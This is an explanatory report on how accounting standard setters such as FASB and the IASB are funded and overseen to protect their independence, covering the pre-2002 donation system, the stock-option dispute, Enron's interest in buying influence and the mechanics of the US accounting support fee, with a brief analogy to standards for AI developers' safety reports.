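# How accounting standard setters are funded and overseen to keep them independent, and what this offers an AI reporting standard setter

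## What does an accounting standard setter do, and how could those who fund it influence it?

Accounting standards are the rules a company follows when it prepares its financial statements. They determine what counts as income or a cost, which year each belongs in, and what the company has to explain in the notes. The two most important statements are the balance sheet, which shows what the company owns and owes on a given day, and the income statement, which shows its revenue and expenses over a quarter or a year. The difference between revenue and expenses is the company's net income, or profit. Shareholders, lenders and analysts read these statements because they cannot see inside the company, and they can compare companies only if those companies follow the same rules. Auditors check the statements against the standards, and regulators can act against a company that departs from them.

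An accounting standard setter writes accounting rules, which others enforce. The main ones are the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) in the United States and the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) in much of the rest of the world. Companies and audit firms have a stake in what the rules say, but they also have much of the expertise a standard setter needs and have historically provided much of its funding. Funding and oversight arrangements exist largely to manage this conflict of interest.

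### How one rule can change a profit

Accounting rules can be worth fighting over because a single rule can decide whether a company reports a profit. For example, many companies, especially technology companies, pay part of their wages in stock options, which give employees the right to buy the company's shares later at a price fixed today. If the company does well, employees can buy the shares for less than they are worth and keep the gain. Since no cash leaves the company, its managers can argue that there is nothing to deduct from profit.

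*Accounting for Employee Stock Options* (Ruud 2004), a paper for the US Congressional Budget Office, gives the example of a firm that has revenue of $1,000 and owes its staff $1,000 in pay. It gives them $800 in cash and options worth $200. If the firm must deduct the market value of the options, its profit is zero. If it may instead deduct what employees would gain by using the options the day they received them, it deducts nothing for them, because the fixed price at which employees can buy shares equals the current share price. The firm then reports a profit of $200, although its business is the same. Ruud concluded that the $200 is an overstatement and that no later entry in the books reverses it.

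In November 2002 the network equipment maker Cisco reported quarterly earnings of $618 million and disclosed that they would have been $250 million had it deducted the $368 million of stock options it had granted. The US rule at the time let companies either deduct the market value of their options or just disclose it in a note, and until 2002 only two major firms, Boeing and Winn-Dixie, had chosen to deduct it. Lyke and Shorter (2005), in *Stock Options*, a briefing for members of Congress, cite an estimate by the investment bank Bear Stearns that deducting options would have cut the 2003 net income of companies in the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 by 44%.

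Careful investors could already find the cost of options in the notes to the accounts, and the evidence on share prices suggests that most had. The consulting firm Towers Perrin followed 335 companies that chose to start deducting the cost of options from profit in 2003. Their shares did about as well as those of 900 large and mid-sized companies over the 150 trading days on either side of the announcement, though Ruud cautioned that companies that volunteer may be the ones that expect no harm. Managers still had reasons to object, because a lower headline profit is plain to investors who never read the notes and to the directors who approve executives' pay. The rule did change behaviour. In a 2005 survey by the accounting firm Deloitte, 75% of senior executives said that they were cutting the number of options they granted or had already done so.

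The opponents of deduction also had serious arguments. They held that the cost falls on existing shareholders, whose share of the company shrinks when employees buy in, and that the company itself loses nothing. They doubted that anyone could reliably price an option that its holder may not sell. Ruud answered that the options replace wages the company would otherwise have paid, and that traders stake their own money on models that price far more complicated options. A company with money at stake can nearly always find a respectable technical case, so a standard setter cannot tell self-interested objections from disinterested ones by their content alone.

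In 1993 FASB proposed requiring companies to deduct the cost of stock options from their profits. Businesses objected fiercely, the Senate passed a resolution against the proposal, and in 1995 FASB settled for letting companies choose between deducting the cost and disclosing it. FASB did not make deduction compulsory until December 2004, and it still faced resistance. The House of Representatives had passed a bill that July to limit the requirement to the options of highly paid executives, and after FASB issued the rule, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) delayed its start by six months for many companies.

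### The bodies and who sits above whom

The SEC, the federal agency that regulates what public companies in the United States report to investors, has the legal power to write accounting standards itself. Since 1973 it has instead relied on FASB, a private body, and accepted its standards as authoritative. In an April policy statement, the SEC (2003) renewed this recognition, its formal decision that FASB's standards satisfy the securities laws. FASB then had seven full-time members, who generally served five-year terms and could serve one more.

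The trustees of the Financial Accounting Foundation (FAF), a private non-profit, appoint FASB's members, oversee how the board works and prepare its budget, but do not write standards. The FAF also houses a sister board that writes standards for state and local governments. FASB's standards cover public companies, private companies and non-profit organisations. In the FAF's 2020 annual report, *Standards That Work*, FASB's chair, Richard Jones, put the collection at more than 11,000 pages.

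Two bodies oversee FASB. The FAF's trustees run the organisation and choose its people. The SEC is outside the organisation, but it can give its views on candidates, reviews the budget each year and decides whether the standards count in law.

The IASB is part of the IFRS Foundation, a non-profit founded in 2001, and issues the International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS). More than 140 jurisdictions (countries and territories with their own reporting laws) use these standards, according to the Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The Foundation also houses a newer board, the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), which writes standards on what companies tell investors about matters such as climate risk; 40 jurisdictions have adopted the ISSB's standards or are moving towards using them. The Foundation's trustees appoint the members of both boards and answer to a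 Monitoring Board of public authorities. No single authority has the role that the SEC has in the United States. Each jurisdiction decides whether its companies must use the standards, and can later reverse that decision.

### Independence and accountability

A standard setter is independent if its members can decide what the standards contain without fear that, as a result, the body will lose income, they will lose their posts, or the standards will lose the legal standing that requires companies to follow them.

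A board can be independent in this sense and still listen to the people it regulates. The IFRS Foundation describes itself as free from "undue influence by any single jurisdiction or stakeholder group", not from all influence. If a bank writes to the IASB to show that a draft rule cannot work, and the IASB rewrites the draft, the bank has influenced the standard by argument, which is what public consultation is for. If the bank gets the same change by hinting that it will stop contributing funds, the board has lost some of its independence, even if the new wording is better.

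FASB did not meet this test in 1995. It yielded to pressure from the Senate, which had passed a resolution against it, even though its published standard made clear that it still preferred compulsory deduction. Lyke and Shorter describe the retreat as tactical, because FASB feared that it might lose its independence. It gave way on one rule to keep the freedom to write others. That may well have been prudent, since FASB got the rule it wanted nine years later, but investors had the weaker rule until then.

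An independent standard setter should still be accountable, and an overseer can hold it to account without telling it what to conclude. Accountability means explaining decisions, following a known procedure, and answering to someone who can act if the work is careless, slow or captured by one interest. The IASB and the ISSB take technical decisions in public meetings, publish the papers beforehand and consult on every proposal, while a committee of Trustees checks that they follow the procedure. The SEC expects FASB to finish its projects in reasonable time, to weigh the expected benefits and costs of each standard, and to take up urgent problems that the SEC's staff refer to it.

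Independence and accountability are in tension in practice, because the same people have to secure both. In the Financial Accounting Foundation's *The Role of the FAF Trustees* (2015), the foundation's president said the trustees must insulate the boards from politics and special interests while ensuring that they remain accountable to everyone with a stake in their work. The SEC wrote in 2003 that it does not dictate the outcome of FASB's projects so long as the conclusions serve investor protection, which the SEC itself judges. It added that it had rarely declined to accept a FASB standard, but FASB's independence has always been subject to that condition.

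### Four points at which influence can enter

Someone who wants to influence a standard setter can work through whoever funds it, appoints its members, approves its budget, or gives its standards legal force.

The simplest way for funders to influence a standard setter is to stop paying, if they can. The IFRS Foundation relies on contributions from jurisdictions, companies, audit firms and other users of its standards, along with income it earns itself. A contributor that dislikes a draft standard can give less the next year without explaining why. Even without a threat, staff who know where the money comes from may soften a draft. No single company can withhold money from FASB in this way, because FASB relies on a compulsory fee that Congress imposed on public companies in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

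Influence through appointments works more slowly. Whoever chooses the next board member can pick someone who already agrees with them, and a member who hopes for a second term has some reason to please whoever grants it. Deloitte's *FAF Board of Trustees Announces Appointments* (2025) records that in November 2025 the FAF's trustees named Catherine Shakespeare to FASB for four years from July 2026 and three new trustees to their own board, so they choose their successors as well as the standard setters. US law requires that a majority of the trustees have had no tie to an accounting firm for at least two years. The same legal criteria set no such limit on company executives, and the FAF has dealt with that by balancing the seats. Of the 18 trustees for 2016, five had long experience as investors, four came mainly from companies that prepare accounts and three from audit firms; the rest were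 government officials, former regulators and an academic.

Those who approve a standard setter's budget may not be those who pay for it. A company that owes a compulsory fee cannot withhold it, but whoever approves the total can still reduce it. A board with fewer staff finishes fewer projects, so budget cuts can affect its work without anyone mentioning a particular standard. In *What is the role of the FAF?*, written when the trustees still had to raise FASB's money, Larson explained that the FAF's bylaws forbade them to use their budgetary powers to influence the boards' agenda. He also admitted that the line between overseeing the boards and steering them was not always clear.

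The trustees' bylaws do not bind the SEC, which has the final word on FASB's fee. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms, draws on a separate fee under the same Act. The SEC recently cut that board's 2026 budget by 9.4% and its fee by 18.4%. According to CFO Dive, some close observers of the board predicted that the cut would limit its enforcement work. That is their reading of the SEC's purpose, and the SEC may simply have wanted to save money. Outsiders usually cannot tell the difference, which makes budget cuts an attractive way to apply pressure. The SEC approved FASB's fee about two months later.

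A standard setter is most vulnerable to losing the legal force of its standards, because a standard that nobody has to follow is only advice. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act left the SEC free to write accounting rules itself and to recognise any number of private standard setters, so FASB has no guaranteed monopoly. Authorities that accept the IFRS Foundation's standards could likewise stop accepting them. On 10 September 2025 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, threatened to reconsider a nearly two-decade-old decision that lets foreign companies use international standards when they report to US investors. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Chair Threatens Global Companies’ Accounting Flexibility* (2025) reports his complaint that work on climate reporting could draw money and attention away from accounting. Cooley's *SEC Chair Atkins Urges IFRS Foundation to Forego ISSB Support* quotes the SEC's original reasoning,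 which treated the Foundation's ability to secure "stable funding" for the IASB as a relevant factor. Unstable funding can therefore also put a standard setter's legal standing in question.

### Why the question arises for AI safety reports

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish reports on how they tested a model for dangerous abilities and what safeguards they put around it. Whoever writes the rules for those reports will face choices much like the one over stock options, such as whether a developer must publish the result of every dangerous-capability test or may summarise them, and whether a failed safeguard belongs among the main findings or in an appendix. These choices could delay a release, alarm customers or bring in a regulator, so developers have a motive to influence them. Developers also have most of the relevant expertise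 and plenty of money, and there are so few of them that any one developer's contribution would be hard to replace. In accounting, investors act as a counterweight, because they lose money when accounts mislead them and large investors employ people to read the notes. The counterweight may be weaker for AI, because the people an unsafe model might harm are scattered and most of them will never read a safety report.

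## How were standard setters funded before 2002, and what went wrong?

Before 2002, the bodies that wrote American accounting standards depended on the accountants and companies that had to follow them. Reforms in the early 1970s gave the standard setter full-time members and separate trustees, and a dispute in 1996 changed who those trustees were. Outside contributions remained voluntary until Congress replaced them with a compulsory fee in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

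### From the accountants' committees to FASB

When Congress created the SEC in 1934, it gave the agency power over how companies present their accounts. For almost four decades the SEC let committees of the accountants' professional body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), set the standards. Huber (2016) recounts in *The SEC's Ultra Vires Recognition of the FASB* that critics accused the SEC of abandoning its duty and the AICPA of having a conflict of interest. Accountants sold audits to the companies that the standards governed, so a strict standard could upset their clients.

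The last of these committees, the Accounting Principles Board, consisted of volunteers who kept full-time jobs in accounting firms or industry. A member who voted for an unpopular rule went back to an employer that might have opposed it. In March 1972 a study group under Francis Wheat, a former SEC commissioner, proposed a smaller board of seven full-time members. A new foundation would choose the members, raise the money and review the board's performance.

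Each change dealt with a weakness of the old committee. Full-time members would have no other employer to please, and trustees outside the AICPA would appoint them. The trustees would also raise the money, so board members would not have to ask for donations from the companies whose accounting they were about to change. The founders incorporated the FAF in 1972, and FASB replaced the old committee in 1973. In December of that year, the SEC announced in Accounting Series Release No. 150 that it would look to the private sector for standards.

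Wheat's group wrote in its report that the tie between the board and the accounting profession "must remain strong", according to the SEC Historical Society's *Financial Accounting Standards Board*. The profession continued to supply much of the board's money and many of its people. By mid-2012, 18 of the 43 people who had served on FASB, and all but one of its chairs, had come directly from accounting firms.

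### Who paid for FASB

FASB's income came mainly from donations and sales of its publications. *No more donations*, a trade press report by Cheney, gives figures for the last two years of this system. Some figures in the table are rounded, and the 2001 figure for industry and banks is calculated from the change in the following year.

| Source | 2001 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest accounting firms (five in 2001, four in 2002) | $3.54 million | $2.5 million |
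| AICPA | about $0.7 million | none |
| Industry and banks | about $2.0 million | $2.1 million |
| All donations, including smaller donors | $6.6 million | $5.3 million |
| Sales of publications | $14.74 million | $13.6 million |

The individual changes in donations do not add up exactly to the fall in the total, so the smaller figures are approximate. The overall proportions are more reliable. Donations made up about 31% of the combined $21.3 million in 2001, close to Accounting Today's estimate that a third of FASB's money came from contributions and two-thirds from publications.

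The five largest accounting firms gave equal amounts, about $700,000 each in 2001. Together they provided more than half of the donations but only about 17% of the combined income. If one firm had stopped giving, FASB would have lost about 3% of that income, an unwelcome loss but one it could have survived. The five had more leverage as a group, and they had similar interests because they audited most large companies.

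Investors gave almost nothing, although the standards exist for their benefit. An investor can read a company's accounts without helping to pay for the standards behind them, and each investor gains only a little from a better standard. Voluntary donations therefore came mostly from people who might want a weaker standard.

Sales were a safer source of income because an accountant who disliked a new standard still needed a copy of it. But a body that depends on selling its standards has some reason to keep issuing new ones, and Cheney notes that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required the SEC to consider whether publication sales compromised FASB's independence.

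### How the FAF tried to keep donors at a distance

The FAF's main protection was the separation between the trustees, who raised the money, and the board, which wrote the standards. Its 1972 articles of incorporation gave the board "sole and exclusive" authority over standards, which reinforced the bylaw against steering the board through its budget. New board members also had to give up their old jobs with no guarantee of getting them back. David Tweedie, who then chaired the IASB, described this rule in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee after the collapse of the energy company Enron (*Accounting Reform and Investor Protection*, 2003).

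The FAF also kept a reserve, which it hoped would eventually cover a full year's operating costs. In 2002 it lost the donation from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that had audited Enron, when the firm collapsed. The four surviving firms gave less than before, and the AICPA skipped its usual contribution of $2 per member. The FAF withdrew $3.75 million from the reserve that year to pay its operating costs.

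This was not necessarily a reprisal. The AICPA's spokesperson said that FASB had enough in reserve and that the new Act discouraged such gifts. But a donor that did want to punish FASB could have given the same explanation. The FAF's internal rules could stop a trustee from passing on a donor's displeasure, but they could not make the donor contribute.

### The 1996 dispute over the trustees

Companies also tried to gain influence through the FAF's board of trustees. In 1996, the year after FASB retreated on stock options, the Financial Executives Institute, an association of corporate finance chiefs, proposed changes to the foundation, and the FAF seemed receptive. According to the SEC Historical Society, the SEC saw the proposals as an attempt to give companies that prepare accounts control of the FAF and, through it, FASB.

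SEC chair Arthur Levitt threatened to revoke the 1973 release, and with it the SEC's acceptance of FASB's standards, unless representatives of the public interest held a majority of the trustees' seats. In July 1996 the FAF reorganised its board, giving a majority of seats to representatives of the public and of investors and other users of accounts, and only a quarter to representatives of companies that prepare accounts.

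This history gives the SEC's view of the proposals. A finance chief could have replied that companies deserve a larger say because they bear the cost of every new standard. Still, the timing makes the SEC's suspicion reasonable.

The threat worked, but if the FAF had refused, the SEC would have had to write the rules itself, find another private body or back down. An SEC chair who wanted friendlier standards could use the same threat. Senator Phil Gramm, who thought Levitt was too involved in accounting standards, told the Senate Banking Committee that Levitt had once mentioned having the home telephone number of FASB's head. Gramm took that as a sign of a problem.

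The settlement changed who held the seats but did not change the donations. Industry and banks were still giving FASB about $2 million a year in 2001.

### What Enron wanted to know

The international standard setter began with a similar model. A new foundation, now the IFRS Foundation, took charge of the restructured IASB. Paul Volcker, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, headed its trustees. He told the Senate Banking Committee that the IASB needed about $15 million a year and that the trustees had written to some 300 of the world's largest companies to ask for it. Almost 150 had contributed by February 2002. The major accounting firms paid about a third of the total, and more than 30 central banks and international institutions gave just over $1 million between them.

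In February 2001 the foundation wrote to Enron, among other companies, asking it for $100,000 a year for five years, less than 1% of the IASB's annual costs. David Duncan, the Andersen partner in charge of Enron's audit, then e-mailed colleagues for advice. A Senate inquiry under Carl Levin released the e-mail a year later, and the Los Angeles Times' *Enron Plan Sought to Shift Blame* quoted its main passage.

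Duncan wrote that Enron's chief accounting officer, Rick Causey, was inclined to agree to the request because of Enron's "desire to increase their exposure and influence in rulemaking broadly". Causey also wanted to know whether such commitments would "add any formal or informal access to this process". Duncan asked his colleagues for anything that would help Enron decide.

The e-mail is good evidence of a donor's motive, though second-hand, because an auditor was describing what his client wanted. It does not show that anyone at the foundation offered access, because Duncan was asking other Andersen staff whether a donation would buy it.

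Accounts differ on how Enron answered the foundation's request for money. The Los Angeles Times reported that Enron pledged $500,000, while Volcker testified that Enron had agreed to half of what the foundation asked for and had suggested that the foundation send an invoice. A foundation official recalled a letter in which Enron suggested that it would be "delighted to contribute", according to part of a Wall Street Journal report that Coyle posted to a mailing list. In all three accounts, Enron never paid.

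Enron had little opportunity to influence the IASB, which officially began work in April 2001, because Enron filed for bankruptcy that December. The IASB also did not seem lenient towards companies. Tweedie told the senators that it was leaning towards requiring companies to deduct the cost of stock options from profit.

Volcker thought the wide spread of donors and countries protected the IASB better than the American system protected FASB. He had a point about any single donor, since Enron's $100,000 would have mattered little. But the trustees could not tell which donors shared Causey's motives. Duncan's e-mail became public only because Enron collapsed and investigators went through the records. Other companies may have given for good reasons, but outsiders could not check.

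### Why Congress chose a compulsory fee

The day after Levin's inquiry released the e-mail, Volcker and Tweedie appeared before the Senate Banking Committee. Its chair, Paul Sarbanes, complained that FASB had to go round "with a tin cup" and asked whether an automatic levy could replace donations.

Volcker disliked asking for money, but he did not think direct funding from Congress was appropriate. A levy on listed companies might work, but neither the companies nor the stock exchanges were keen, and a fair levy for an international body would have to cover most of the world.

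Tweedie described a third approach, from when he chaired the UK's Accounting Standards Board. The government, the accounting institutes and London's financial sector each paid a third of the board's funding. He said that he often clashed with the finance minister, Gordon Brown, but that Brown's government never threatened to withdraw its share. Sarbanes thought this arrangement was more likely to produce independence than the American one. He added that Congress had just given up about $15 billion in fees over ten years, a tiny part of which could have paid for standard setting.

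Others argued more directly for secure funding. Harold Williams, who chaired the SEC from 1977 to 1981, told the committee that FASB could take on harder problems, and do so faster, if its money did not come from the profession or companies. Michael Sutton, the SEC's chief accountant at the time of the 1996 dispute, called for funding that did not depend on people with "a stake in the outcome of the process".

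The Senate Banking Committee's report on the bill, *Public Company Accounting Reform and Investor Protection Act of 2002* (2002), records that witnesses overwhelmingly wanted guaranteed funding for FASB and for the new board that would inspect auditors. The committee wanted to remove any need for FASB to seek contributions from accounting firms or from companies that had to follow its rules. It proposed a compulsory fee on public companies, with larger companies generally paying more. It also made this kind of funding a condition of recognition, so a standard setter that went back to relying on donations would no longer qualify.

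The House of Representatives was less concerned about the money. In June, the House Energy and Commerce Committee considered a draft bill that would have given FASB's standards federal recognition and told the board which rules to fix, but the bill did not deal with funding (*The Financial Accounting Standards Board Act*, 2002). Volcker wrote to the subcommittee's chair in favour of more assured financing, "free from threats of withholding funds", whether the pressure came from business or politics.

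The evidence that donors had influenced FASB's standards was much weaker than the agreement on a fee suggests. Volcker testified that people who expected a standard to harm them threatened to withdraw their support, but he named no donor and no standard. The Senate Banking Committee cited trouble over withheld money, but at bodies that oversaw auditors. Cheney wrote only that discontented firms and companies "could, theoretically" threaten to stop paying FASB.

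The clearest case of influence on FASB, its retreat over stock options, came through Congress. A Senate statement in the Congressional Record recalled that both companies and audit firms had fought the proposal "tooth and nail", so some of FASB's largest donors were among its opponents. These donors may have hinted at their donations, but they did not need to, because the Senate pressured FASB in public. Sarbanes said that when private interests got nowhere with FASB, they went to Congress to get it to pressure FASB.

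A compulsory fee does nothing to stop that kind of lobbying. It was still a sensible reform, because it took away a threat donors could make in private and removed a reason for investors to distrust the standards. However, as the SEC Historical Society points out, it also gives the government more opportunity to interfere with FASB's funding and agenda.

The change left a gap in FASB's income because the board stopped accepting donations at the end of 2002, before the SEC had settled how the fee would work. In January 2003 the FAF took another $1.75 million from its reserve to keep FASB running.

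## How does the US accounting support fee work?

The accounting support fee is a compulsory annual charge on issuers, the companies and investment funds whose securities bring them under US reporting law. It replaced donations to FASB. Section 109 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created two such fees, one for FASB and one for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms.

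The FAF first decides how much of FASB's budget the fee should cover. A formula then divides that amount among issuers according to the market value of their shares. Companies don't negotiate their individual payments, so a company's opposition to a new standard doesn't affect how its fee is calculated.

### From the budget to the bill

Section 109 requires the standard setter to approve its budget at least a month before its financial year begins. The FAF's trustees approved FASB's 2025 budget on 19 November 2024, and the FAF sent it to the SEC three days later, according to the SEC's *Order Regarding Review of Financial Accounting Standards Board (“FASB”) Accounting Support Fee* (2025).

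The SEC has less formal power over FASB's funding than over the PCAOB's. The Act requires the SEC to approve the PCAOB's budget and fee, but it makes FASB's fee "subject to review" and leaves approval of the budget to FASB's own procedures. The SEC still looks at how FASB plans to spend the money. For 2025, it reviewed the budgets of FASB and the FAF and considered how they fitted with the budget of the FAF's other board, which sets government accounting standards. That board has a separate fee, and without this check public companies could end up paying for some of its work through shared costs.

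At the end of its review, the SEC decides whether the fee is consistent with Section 109. On 17 January 2025 it decided that the 2025 fee was, and said that FASB could act on the decision. The order does not discuss any accounting standard or project. The decision on the 2026 fee came later in the year, on 11 March, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps FASB Accounting Fees Steady for 2026* (2026), a short summary of the SEC's notice. The fee arrangements stayed the same, but an FAF spokesperson told CFO Dive (2026) that the total had fallen by 11%.

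The PCAOB then bills issuers for both fees. Section 109 lets the standard setter use a collection agent, and the FAF chose the PCAOB, which has to bill the same companies anyway.

Companies receive their bills for the fee months after FASB starts spending its budget for the year. In 2026 the FAF expected the bills to arrive in late April or early May, and payment is due 30 days after the PCAOB sends the invoice. Companies therefore did not have to pay before late May, almost five months into FASB's year. If FASB spends its $55.3 million budget for 2026 evenly, it will have spent about $23 million by the end of May. It has other income to cover part of that, but a standard setter with this timetable needs a reserve even if every company pays on time.

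### How the formula divides the fee

Each issuer's bill depends on its market capitalisation, which is its share price multiplied by the number of its shares. Section 109 sets out the calculation:

Issuer's bill = total fee × (issuer's market capitalisation ÷ market capitalisation of all paying issuers)

Both figures are monthly averages over the 12 months before the budget year. The PCAOB takes them from established market data services, which get share counts mainly from companies' filings. Neither FASB nor the PCAOB has to judge what a particular company should pay.

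The total fee is set before it is divided among companies, so a rising stock market does not bring FASB more money. If every company doubled in value, every bill would stay the same. A company whose value stays the same can get a smaller bill if other companies grow, or a larger one if they shrink.

The PCAOB's rules add two thresholds. According to the PCAOB's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a company pays only if its average market capitalisation is above $75 million, and an investment fund pays only if its value is above $500 million. The rules also count a fund at 10% of its value, so a $2 billion fund pays the same as a $200 million company. The Act allows the fee to differ between classes of issuers in this way.

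Funds probably get the discount for two reasons. First, a fund mostly owns securities that other organisations have issued. If it holds $2 billion of shares in large US companies, those companies already pay the fee on that $2 billion, so charging the fund in full would charge for the same value twice. Second, a fund's accounts tend to be simpler, since they consist largely of investments and their prices. A manufacturer has to account for sales, factories, leases and pay, so it relies on far more of FASB's standards.

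Shareholders of listed companies pay for FASB standards that many others use for free. Private companies and non-profits pay nothing because they are not issuers. An issuer also pays nothing if its shares are not publicly priced at least once a month, so a company that has sold only bonds to the public would be exempt. A company in bankruptcy can have its share of the fee set at zero if its lawyers confirm that it meets the SEC's conditions for reduced reporting.

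Foreign companies can owe the fee too. Many Canadian companies list the same class of shares in Canada and the United States, and the PCAOB counts all the shares in that class, including those that trade in Canada. Its staff guidance does not exempt foreign companies that use international standards in their US reports, so a company can help pay for FASB even though it does not follow FASB's rules.

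Each year the PCAOB decides on a single date who owes the fee, so a company that stops being an issuer the next day still has to pay. For a company that joined the market partway through the previous year, the PCAOB averages only the months for which it had a share price.

### A worked example

The 2025 fee was $32.8 million, and an 11% cut gives about $29.2 million for 2026. The table below assumes that all paying issuers have a combined value of $60 trillion, with funds counted at a tenth of their value. The $60 trillion is a round number for illustration, not the PCAOB's own total. At that total, an issuer pays about 49 cents for every $1 million of value that the formula counts.

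| Issuer | Market value | Value the formula counts | Share of the fee | Bill for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large company | $3 trillion | $3 trillion | 5% | about $1.46 million |
| Small listed company | $300 million | $300 million | 0.0005% | about $146 |
| Investment fund | $2 billion | $200 million | 0.0003% | about $97 |
| Company just above the threshold | $75 million | $75 million | 0.0001% | about $37 |

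A different base would change every bill by the same proportion. If the base were $70 trillion, the very large company would pay about $1.25 million and the small one about $125.

In 2024, 8,706 companies paid a total of $42.9 million, an average of about $4,900. Most companies pay much less, because a few very large ones raise the average. In the example, a company would have to be worth about $10 billion to owe $4,900.

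The very large company's $1.46 million would cover about 2.6% of FASB's 2026 budget. In 2001, each of the five largest accounting firms contributed about 3% of FASB's income, so the biggest payer may provide about as large a share now as it did then, but it can no longer choose whether to pay.

The formula also protects FASB's funding if a large payer disappears. When Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, FASB lost the firm's donation. If the $3 trillion company in the example left the market before the PCAOB calculated the bills, the remaining issuers would cover its share. The small company's bill would rise from about $146 to about $154, and FASB would receive the same total.

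The fee is tiny compared with the effect a standard can have on a company's reported profit. If FASB raised the fee by $1 million, the small company would pay $5 more and the $3 trillion company $50,000 more. Expensing stock options alone would have cut Cisco's profit by $368 million in a single quarter. Companies would save very little by getting the fee cut, so a serious campaign against it would more likely be about the standards than the cost.

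### What happens if a company does not pay

Section 109 also amended the Securities Exchange Act, the main law on public companies' reporting, to require every issuer to pay its share. The PCAOB charges interest of 6% a year on late payments, which would cost the $3 trillion company about $240 a day. A year's interest on the small company's $146 bill would be less than $9, so interest alone would not worry most companies.

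The stronger sanction works through the company's auditor. The PCAOB's rules forbid an audit firm to sign an unqualified opinion (a statement, without reservations, that the accounts follow the standards) for a company with an overdue share of either fee. The rules also bar the firm from agreeing to the reuse of an earlier opinion or signing the reports on the company's controls that securities law requires. Listed companies have to publish audited accounts every year, so a company that refused to pay $146 might be unable to file its annual report properly.

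If a company pays its bill late but leaves out the interest, its share is still overdue and its auditor still cannot sign.

Auditors can quickly check whether a company has paid its share of the fee. The easiest way is to rely on a statement from the company's managers, though this depends on their honesty. Auditors can also check the PCAOB's own records by asking its staff or looking at the list of paid-up issuers on its website. A company missing from the list does not necessarily owe money, because the list leaves out issuers whose share is zero and can lag behind recent payments.

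The PCAOB allows three exceptions to the ban:

- **A pending challenge.** A company can ask the PCAOB to correct its bill, normally within 60 days of the first invoice, and its auditor may sign while the request is pending. The company has to show that the PCAOB put it in the wrong class or made a mistake in the calculation. An objection to one of FASB's standards is not a ground for a challenge.
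- **An urgent filing.** The auditor may sign once for each year's fee if the company needs the opinion to file a report with the SEC or issue securities. The firm has to notify the PCAOB by the next business day after the filing, and the exception lasts no more than 15 business days from then. The company still owes the money.
- **Very small debts.** Until further notice, the PCAOB will not enforce the ban if the company owes less than $50 on each fee.

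In the example, any company worth less than about $103 million would owe FASB under $50. Few of these companies could use the third exception to avoid paying altogether, because they would also owe the PCAOB, whose budget is several times larger. The exception is more useful for small unpaid balances, such as a few dollars of interest that would otherwise delay an audit.

These rules make it hard for a company to withhold payment in protest. It can delay for a few weeks, but then it must pay or put its audit at risk. The rules also require audit firms, some of which were FASB's largest donors before 2002, to check whether their clients have paid. A firm cannot overlook a client's unpaid fee, even if both dislike a standard.

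### Where the rest of FASB's money comes from

FASB's budget for 2026 is $55.3 million, including its share of the FAF's costs. The accounting support fee covers $29.2 million of that, or about 53%, and the remaining $26 million or so has to come from other sources.

FASB could probably charge issuers much more than it does. Section 109 makes "all of the budget" of the standard setter payable from the fee, and caps the fee at its "recoverable budget expenses", which may include operating costs, capital spending and accrued items (costs incurred but not yet paid). The Financial Accounting Foundation has described FASB's recoverable expenses as the expenses and other cash needs of standard setting in the Foundation's annual operating and capital budget. If the whole 2026 budget qualifies, FASB is charging only a little over half of what the law allows.

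The cap matters because issuers must pay the fee. Without it, a standard setter could charge more than it needed and build up large reserves or spend the money on other work. The cap ties the fee to a budget that the trustees have approved and the SEC can examine. The trustees could still approve an extravagant budget, so the SEC's review is still useful.

Most of FASB's other income has come from publishing, as it did before the fee. In 2006, the fee raised $22.4 million from about 8,800 companies, while publications and subscriptions brought in $17.1 million, or 41% of the FAF's revenue, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Professional Issues* (2007). By 2018, publishing was down to 33% of the FAF's revenue, with 52% coming from FASB's fee and the other 15% from the fee for government accounting standards.

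Section 109 allows this extra income, such as publication sales, only if it does not endanger the standard setter's "actual and perceived independence". The SEC decides whether a source of income passes this test. Because the test includes perceived independence, the SEC can object to income that would give investors a reason to suspect influence, without showing that a payment has influenced a standard. A large gift from an audit firm would be an obvious example, but the FAF has told the SEC that neither it nor its boards accept contributions from the accounting profession.

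The FAF also has reserves, which it drew on before the fee began. By the end of 2006 its net assets (what it owned minus what it owed) had reached $57.5 million, more than its $41.6 million revenue that year, though some of those assets may not have been available to spend. Because the fee cannot exceed FASB's planned costs, any growth in the reserves has to come mainly from other income or from spending less than planned.

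Reserves can also reduce what companies pay. In 2015 the Financial Accounting Foundation used $19.0 million from its reserve fund to lower that year's fees, according to its *Management’s Discussion and Analysis*. As planned, it spent more than its operating revenue that year. Returning money to companies this way is fair to them, but it leaves FASB with less in reserve if a future fee arrives late.

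### Why the fee fell after 2024

The fee fell by almost a third in two years, from $42.9 million in 2024 to $32.8 million in 2025 and about $29.2 million in 2026. Changes in the stock market or the number of payers cannot explain the drop, because they affect only how the PCAOB divides the total.

Lower spending explains only a small part of the latest fall in the fee. The fee fell by $3.6 million in 2026, while FASB's budget fell by about $1 million from just over $56 million in 2025. Other sources must therefore cover roughly $3 million more than they did in 2025. That money could come from publishing, investments or reserves. Reserves are a likely source because the FAF used them in 2015, but the published totals do not show the source.

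The $10.1 million fall between 2024 and 2025 is harder to explain by spending alone. FASB would have needed a budget of about $66 million in 2024, followed by a cut of about 15% in one year. A larger contribution from reserves or other income is more plausible here too.

FASB made some savings in 2026 by cutting three permanent technical posts and reducing paid time off, but it also added two fellows and raised pay by an average of 3%, according to the FAF's budget report. The FAF bases the budget on the projects that FASB plans to work on, and an FAF spokesperson told CFO Dive that the total was "appropriate to support the FASB's operations".

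Two outside observers agreed that the cuts would make little difference. Jack Castonguay, who teaches accounting at Hofstra University, saw them as ordinary cost-cutting and pointed out that FASB has fewer large projects now than in recent years, when it was finishing work on leases and cryptocurrency. Francine McKenna, who teaches at Montclair State University and writes a newsletter on accounting, thought priorities matter more than money. She expected favoured projects such as crypto to move very fast, while others would never reach the agenda or would take as long as FASB's revenue rule, which by her count took 14 years.

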